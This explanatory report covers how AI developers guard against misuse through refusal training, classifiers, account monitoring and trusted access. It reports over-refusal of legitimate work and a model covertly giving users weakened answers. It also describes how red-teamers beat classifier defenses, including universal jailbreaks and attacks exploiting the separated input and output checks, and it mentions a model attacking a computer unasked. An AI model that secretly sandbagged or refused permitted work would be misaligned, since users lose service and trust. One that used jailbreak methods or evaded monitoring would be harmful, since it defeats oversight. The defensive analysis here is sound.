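# Shared Misuse Safeguards at AI Developers: Content Classifiers, Account Monitoring and Trusted Access

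## What are misuse safeguards, and what does the shared design consist of?

Misuse safeguards are measures AI developers take to stop people from using their models to do deliberate harm. The leading developers concentrate their strongest safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and they guard both in much the same way. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen conversations with separate models, watch accounts for patterns of abuse, and loosen the restrictions for users they have vetted.

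### Misuse, misalignment and dual-use knowledge

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI model, as when a criminal gets a model to write ransomware. In misalignment, the harm comes from the model's own faulty aims, as when a model breaks into a computer nobody told it to touch because that helps it finish a task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in the second edition of an international scientific assessment of AI risks, putting cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use" and loss of human control under "malfunctions".

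Some protections guard against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes stronger defenses against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". A filter that blocks an attack on someone else's network works the same way whether the user or the model initiated the attack, but identity checks help only when the threat comes from the user.

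Biology and cybersecurity get the most attention because misuse in these fields could do so much harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for testing models for dangerous abilities, counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Few things a chatbot could help one person do would come near that scale, but spreading a dangerous virus or attacking the computers that run a power grid or payment system might.

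The evidence of danger is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations. For biology, they report that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a weapon.

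Developers could in principle keep such knowledge out of their models, but most of it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A laboratory that develops a vaccine may need to grow and modify a virus, and some of the same skills would help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Security engineers look for software flaws to repair, and attackers can use the same flaws to break in. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier update to the same assessment, note that removing harmful material from training data shows promise against complex harms such as weapons development. They also note that holding abilities back has a commercial cost. Coding, for example, is highly valuable to honest customers and also useful for attacks. So developers mostly leave the ability in the model and try to control what the model outputs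 and who receives it.

### The four parts

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is an early document that shows all four parts together. It covers an assistant that browses the web and runs code. OpenAI trained that model to refuse every request for help with biological weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology.

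Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In ChatGPT agent, classifiers screened all traffic, including users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

Account-level monitoring means looking for misuse across all of a user's activity over time, and using warnings, human review and bans to address it. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combined automated scanning with review by specialists in biological threats. It also took steps against banned users who come back under new accounts, and it may notify the police in extreme cases.

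Trusted access gives verified users a less restricted or more capable model. OpenAI was still building such a program for biodefense and the life sciences when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Anthropic lets some users access models without classifier restrictions on their output.

### Jailbreaks and layered defense

The first three parts are used together because each sometimes fails. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, though each tester sets its own exact threshold. Anthropic is most concerned about jailbreaks that yield detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. In OpenAI's bounty program, invited researchers try to get through a "ladder" of several steps with a single strategy.

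Universal jailbreaks matter more than isolated failures because building a weapon takes many steps. OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts to map how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and concluded that the attacker would have to keep probing the model over weeks or months. A single leaked answer would therefore help them little. Anthropic says it does not design its strongest protections to stop jailbreaks that work only in isolated cases, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

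Engineers call layering imperfect protections "defense in depth". Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the holes rarely line up. They count training as the first slice, filters on the running product as the second, and monitoring after release as the third, followed by society's capacity to absorb harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training fails on one harmful request in 20, and the classifier misses one in 20 of those that reach it. If the two fail independently, one request in 400 gets through. That assumption is optimistic, since a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. An attacker can also keep trying, and someone who makes 400 separate attempts at odds of one in 400 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. This is a good reason to monitor accounts as well as single requests,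 because a ban reduces the number of attempts, which neither of the other layers does.

In a recent outside test, one layer of safeguards failed while the others held. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before release and published the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. Without the classifiers as a second layer, the failure of the model's own refusals would have reached users. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the classifiers. The test covered a single task, so it is weak evidence about the safeguards as a whole.

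Trusted access is not a layer in this sense. It takes slices away, on purpose, for people the developer has reason to believe.

The shared design also depends on the model running on the developer's own computers. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without a classifier or an account that the developer could ban. Anthropic therefore also uses more than 100 security controls to protect against theft. The design doesn't cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

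### One request, two users

Suppose someone pastes in the public notice of a known flaw in web-server software and asks for a short program that proves the flaw is real. An administrator checking whether a patch has worked could send the same request as an attacker trying to break into unpatched servers. The details of the response vary between developers and models, but it would go roughly as follows.

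The first user is anonymous. Refusal training acts first, and the model will probably explain the flaw and how to fix it but decline to write a working attack. If the user rephrases the request and gets the model to write the attack anyway, a classifier checks the exchange and may stop it. What the user sees next depends on the product. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review an action that Astra's safeguards have flagged, whereas a task running through the API, which other software uses to call the model, stops.

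Suppose the classifier misses it too. One question about one published flaw gives account-level monitoring little evidence of misuse. If the same account goes on to ask about a dozen more flaws and then supplies the network addresses of a hospital, the pattern is much clearer, and a human reviewer may warn or ban the user. Monitoring can also affect the first layer. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Trusted access does not apply to this user, who has not verified their identity with the developer.

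The second user works on a hospital's security team and has passed the developer's vetting. Trusted access comes first in her case because it changes how the other safeguards behave. The model she can use may write the test program without refusing, and the classifiers may allow it or may not apply to her at all. Monitoring then matters more, because someone else could take over her account or she could misuse it herself.

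A third case is the honest administrator who never applied for vetting. The safeguards cannot distinguish her from the anonymous user, and if they block her legitimate request, the error is called a false positive. Axios reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may also slow, pause or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Tightening the filters to stop more thieves also blocks more honest users like the administrator, which is the main reason developers vet users.

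### When the stronger safeguards switch on

Developers apply the full set of protections only to some models. Each developer publishes a framework that names certain dangerous abilities and sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, the stronger safeguards apply if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

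The first activations were precautionary. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, a set of protections against sophisticated non-state attackers. The company had not determined whether the model needed these protections, and it kept the option of removing them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Earlier models had run under Level 2, where the measures against misuse included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Level 3 added constitutional classifiers, a second set of classifiers that look for jailbreaks after they occur, and a bounty for outsiders who find vulnerabilities.

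OpenAI followed in July, treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. Google DeepMind made a similar decision in the same period. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three companies acted because tests before release could not rule out the danger.

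None of this proves that the models of 2025 could have helped a novice build a weapon, but it meant the companies could no longer argue that their models were plainly incapable of it and had to show that their safeguards worked. OpenAI's argument for ChatGPT agent rested on three claims: that users could not cause severe harm along the routes it had studied, that the company would notice any dangerous help that got past its safeguards and respond before the misuse led to severe harm, and that extra security made the theft of an unrestricted version of the model less likely. The second claim depends on those weeks or months of probing, so it applies poorly to cybersecurity, where a working attack program may be usable immediately.

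The thresholds have since moved furthest in cybersecurity. OpenAI's scale has a level above High, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a model in development. When it released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, it said Astra had reached Critical. By then the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company.

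The successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on November 17, 2026. OpenAI rates both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that they should also be rated Critical for biology, but was not confident of this.

A Critical rating has not kept a model off the market. The public can use these models because their developer judges the safeguards good enough, so a pressing question is whether the safeguards stop a determined attacker and how much they burden everyone else. Another is why different companies' safeguards are so similar. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions turning some practices into law. The shared design may be a de facto standard, a practice that most of an industry follows although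 no authority requires it. Or the companies may have copied one another, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the design is sound.

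## How do refusal training and content classifiers work, and what do they cost?

### Refusal training

Late in training, once a model can hold a conversation and follow instructions, developers teach it to refuse unsafe requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI traditionally used for ChatGPT. The company treated each request as safe or unsafe, and trained the model to answer the safe ones in full and decline the rest. Someone asking how to make methamphetamine would get only a one-sentence refusal with an apology.

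This works well on openly malicious requests. It is less reliable when the purpose is unclear, because the model has learned to judge what the user seems to want and must infer that from the wording. For example, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI used two wordings to ask o3, a model the company released in April 2025, for the same technical figures about igniting a firework material. It supplied the figures for one wording and flatly refused the other, although the answer would have been equally useful to a criminal either way.

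An all-or-nothing rule also works badly for dual-use subjects. A general account of how viruses mutate does no harm, while a detailed laboratory procedure might. If the model can only comply or refuse, the developer must either turn away students and researchers or risk giving out the procedure.

### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. This method trains the model to keep its answers within safe limits and to give less weight to the user's apparent intent.

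Training starts with worked examples. To make them, OpenAI gives an existing reasoning model a request and the written policy for that kind of content, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. Another model, also given the policy, discards unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests, so it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. The examples show it when to answer directly, when to give general guidance without operational detail, and when to decline, give a reason and suggest an alternative.

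Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes its own answers, and training strengthens whatever tendencies produced the high-scoring ones. One scoring model rates safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. A second scoring model rates helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and an answer can score well on helpfulness by offering good alternatives as well as by doing what the user asked. The reward is the product of the two:

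r = h × s

Some invented scores show the effect. Complete instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. If the model adds a little too much detail, helpfulness might rise to 0.8 while safety falls to 0.5, and the reward drops to 0.4.

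OpenAI also changed the underlying policy. The test used to be whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can give a broad overview of well-known methods when asked how car thieves operate. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model refuses to answer even questions the policy would otherwise permit.

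Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training: one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, it matched the refusal-trained version for safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

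Human reviewers, who did not know which version had written each answer, broadly agreed with the automatic grades. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%.

The gap between OpenAI's released models was wider. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the matched pair is better evidence about the training method. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward constructive answers, describes a growing body of similar research on safe responses that explain and offer alternatives.

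### Why developers added a separate screen

Refusal training has improved a great deal since then. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks with the production classifiers switched off. Astra withheld unsafe help in 98.2% of attacks in the most severe biological category and 91.5% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 10.3% and 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison overstates the improvement because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. About one in 12 cybersecurity attacks still worked on Astra.

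The stricter training also had a price. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's rate.

A separate classifier gives the developer another chance to catch what the model lets through. The developer can retrain it after a new attack without retraining the main model. The classifier may also make different mistakes from the main model. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

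OpenAI used such a screen before GPT-5. The digital-policy project CADE reported in *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* that the company ran a reasoning monitor alongside o3 and o4-mini to detect prompts about chemical and biological threats. Anthropic has published more about how it builds and tests its classifiers, and its two papers are the best source on the costs.

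### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues built the first version to stop universal jailbreaks that would get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and described it in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). Anthropic has since replaced the system but kept much of the method.

The method begins with the constitution, a list of plain-language rules naming the kinds of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The allowed categories are essential for keeping false positives down, because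 they show the classifier which content on a sensitive subject is not dangerous.

A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a model that hasn't been trained to be harmless, since an ordinary model would refuse to write many of them. The model writes requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and it has a model invent new attacks. It also adds ordinary harmless requests from contractors. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules, generate new data and retrain.

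Two classifiers learn from this material. The input classifier checks the user's whole prompt and can block it. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. At each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. Users can therefore start reading before the answer is finished.

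Training the output classifier takes some care, because a stopped answer stays stopped. In use, the highest estimate so far decides the outcome, even if later estimates are lower. But training on the highest estimate alone is unstable, since the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues blended the two:

p = (1 − ω) × p_now + ω × p_max

Here p_now is the estimate at the current token and p_max is the highest so far. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The classifier first learns from every token and then gradually adapts to the way Anthropic will use it.

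To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a contest through HackerOne, a company that organizes bounties for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, none of which had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. When the graders required as much detail as a model without safeguards would give, no report had answers to more than five.

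The contest's scores probably overstated the attackers' success. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading more than the classifiers, and that the answers were much less useful than their scores implied. A determined group with more money at stake might have done better, though. The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

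Sharma and colleagues then built a much more practical version, with smaller classifiers, an expanded list of harmless content and new thresholds. In an automated test on chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them.

The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which Anthropic says was not a statistically significant increase. False positives rose more on chemistry questions, so the classifiers affected chemists more than the average suggests. Covering more kinds of weapons also affected the refusal rate, which was about 1.74% when the researchers applied the improved method to all four.

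Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. It withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product because an automatic grader told participants when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the contest. Even so, the result showed that the earlier contest on the prototype had not proved the classifiers secure.

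### The 2026 version

The first system used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer, but the output classifier had no access to the request. In further testing, Anthropic found attacks that exploited this separation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to fix this weakness and reduce the computation required.

They replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer a batch of tokens at a time together with the prompt, because an answer that looks innocent by itself may be plainly harmful next to the question that produced it. In red-teaming, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query fell by about half. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half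 the detail of an unguarded model. But the new system used 50% more compute than the first, because a larger classifier now had to check every answer.

The researchers reduced the cost with a cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go to an expensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the cheap one raises a false alarm, the user usually never notices, so the developer can make it very sensitive. The average cost per exchange is:

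c = c1 + f × c2

In this formula c1 is the cost of the first check, c2 the cost of the second, and f the fraction of exchanges that go on to the second. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting c1 at 1 unit and c2 at 3 gives:

c = 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3

Running the expensive classifier on everything would cost 3 units, so the cascade, at 1.3 units, saves more than half. The first check accounts for 1 of the 1.3 units, or 77%. Even if it never passed anything on, the cost could not fall below 1, so any large further saving has to come from a cheaper first check.

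That check is now a linear probe, a simple detector that uses the guarded model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many.

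A probe this simple needs careful training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to give every harmless opening a moderately high harm score. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe wasn't penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, which prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm. Removing either change made the probe worse.

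The probe proved almost as good as the small separate classifier at catching recorded jailbreaks, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either one, because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe monitors everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The system then blocks an exchange on the basis of a weighted average of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. If the probe's cost is close to zero, the formula becomes:

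c = 0 + 0.055 × 3 = 0.165

This is about an eighth of the cost of the earlier cascade, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. It would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the research.

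Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems:

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

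The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Anthropic ran the system in "shadow" mode, in which it scores real conversations. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% figure from 2025 as its starting point. The table also lists a newer build of the first system at 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's main improvement is that it uses less compute.

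The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the first, a result this good would still occur by chance about one time in nine. Participants in the bounty program also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

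### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses a cascade for both biology and cybersecurity. For Astra, a fast topical classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns either field. If it does, a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply a written policy, classifies the answer using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first check is a topical classifier that screens for sensitive subjects, whereas Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts. A sensitive subject is probably easier to recognize than a jailbreak, especially a new kind of jailbreak. But a topic filter has to pass a lot of legitimate biology and security work to the second stage, which raises f in the cost formula and leaves that stage with more of the difficult judgments.

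OpenAI also monitors activations, a method it first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol and its sibling model Terra. In higher-risk uses, if Astra's activations indicate that it may be about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue, so a false alarm may cause only a short wait. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. Anthropic's probes have the same limitation because they also rely on activations.

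The monitors are designed to block some dual-use help that Astra's own training would allow, such as searching for software flaws on a large scale or troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. This lets OpenAI relax the restriction for vetted users without training a different model.

OpenAI tests the monitors on difficult cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic and synthetic examples of behavior it has not yet seen. In these tests, the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Scores on these difficult cases cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, which is for ordinary traffic. In SecureBio's test on its own set of biology requests, Astra's safeguards stopped more of the harmful requests than Sol's had, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

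### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Because the leading services handle enormous numbers of requests, even a refusal rate of 0.05% can block many harmless ones. Suppose a developer processes 10 million exchanges a day and its classifiers block 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, there are ten such attempts a day. Even if the classifiers catch all ten, the other 4,990 blocked exchanges, or 99.8%, are harmless.

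The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on the true rate of attempts, which nobody outside the companies knows. If one exchange in 10,000 were malicious, there would be 1,000 attempts a day, and classifiers that caught 95% of them would stop 950. About four in five blocks would still fall on honest users, so a single block is weak evidence that someone means harm.

The average rate also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 1% of the traffic concerns biology and all the false positives are in that traffic. The overall rate of 0.05% would then mean a rate of 5% for biology requests, or one in 20. A biologist who sends 50 of these requests in a working day would have two or three wrongly flagged.

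### Complaints and the developers' replies

Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* warns that the classifiers may react to harmless material, such as the long identifiers that version-control software generates. It advises users to explain why such material is there and to keep their instructions simple. This leaves customers to work around some false positives by rewriting legitimate requests.

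Complaints about blocked requests grew in 2026. According to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, users of the coding tool Claude Code filed more than 30 reports in April about blocks on seemingly harmless content, including ordinary programming, computational biology and teaching material on security. On the support forum of Cursor, a code editor that uses Anthropic's models, a customer started a thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. The reply blamed stricter filters at Anthropic and said there were "a lot of false positives on legit code". We can't tell from about 30 reports how common the problem was, because most people who hit a filter don't file one, and neither do users whose work goes smoothly.

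The most severe overblocking was intentional. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to redirect almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The technology site Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research could not itself explain what a prion is. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

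Goldman focused on a different restriction, which applied to requests for help developing advanced AI models. Fable 5 gave these users deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, fewer exchanges than its 2026 weapons classifiers stopped in testing, but it drew far angrier criticism because users could not know when the restriction was applied. The company apologized within a day or so and said it would make the restriction visible.

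Anthropic's explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describes a trade-off. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to choose the hidden version, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible one.

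The biology restrictions took longer to loosen. That August, Anthropic defended the original decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It had judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all biology let people use the model for other work in the meantime.

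Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5. The 85% figure measures the change from an extremely broad filter, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Some certainly are, because Anthropic knowingly blocks requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones, a practice it calls keeping a "safety margin". Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model.

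## What does monitoring accounts add to filtering single requests?

### What a filter on single exchanges misses

A classifier evaluates one exchange at a time, so it can miss misuse in which no single exchange looks harmful. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example from OpenAI. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An administrator or a student could ask either question, but together the questions look more like preparation for a break-in.

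A filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts also misses repeated probing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

People also spread their work over several accounts or use someone else's. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call the model, so that their requests appear to come from that customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. The developer has to notice a change in how the account behaves to spot the thief.

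### From a flag to a ban

Account monitoring starts with the flags that classifiers raise. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, because most flags fall on honest users, but several on the same account are stronger evidence. If classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges, an honest user who has 1,000 exchanges a month will get one false flag every two months on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of that user getting five or more in one month is about one in 6,000.

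Counting flags isn't enough, though. A biologist whose requests trigger the filter one time in 20 would collect about 50 flags in the same month. Someone who sends 20 dangerous requests would collect only 19 flags if the classifier caught all but one. So the automated review that ranks accounts has to consider what the requests were about and what else the account has been doing.

Anthropic's risk score shows what such a ranking can include. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scores 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An account can get up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm. The points for the model's help are higher for tools that can act by themselves, such as Claude Code.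 Because the study covers only banned accounts, it doesn't show how well the score separates attackers from honest security staff.

The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor indicator of its risk. The median account used 16. One espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the way it linked the techniques, so that Claude could carry out one stage of an attack after another with little supervision. A filter that checks single exchanges would have trouble recognizing those links.

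People then review the flagged cases. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read stored conversations from businesses that use its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, the automated systems flag it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

The developer can then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter refusals to users it considers high-risk. In serious cases the developer may also tell the police or other authorities, the victims, and other AI companies whose models the same people may be using.

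### What the developers have caught

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish threat reports about misuse they have found. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), its later bans covered romance scammers, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Google disables the accounts and projects of people who misuse Gemini and uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on the company's work helping organizations respond to break-ins, where it can see some attacks from the victims' side.

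Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the most detailed of these documents, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Only one operation involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

Threat reports can't show how much misuse the companies missed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the increase. Outsiders supplied some leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp, the messaging service, with the tip that started its investigation of a scam network in Cambodia. Anthropic identified a Russian propaganda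 operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group.

Account monitoring can uncover misuse, but sometimes only late. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be the work of the espionage group with the maximum risk score. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had divided their work into small tasks that seemed innocent, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

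Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. But the group had tried to get into about 30 companies and government agencies, and in a few cases it succeeded and took private data. Ten days was a long time for an operation that made several requests a second at its peak.

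In the second case, from May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to study changes that make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

Anthropic found a platform that already served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its users' locations and reached Claude through a service that kept no records of their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed the authorities and other AI companies.

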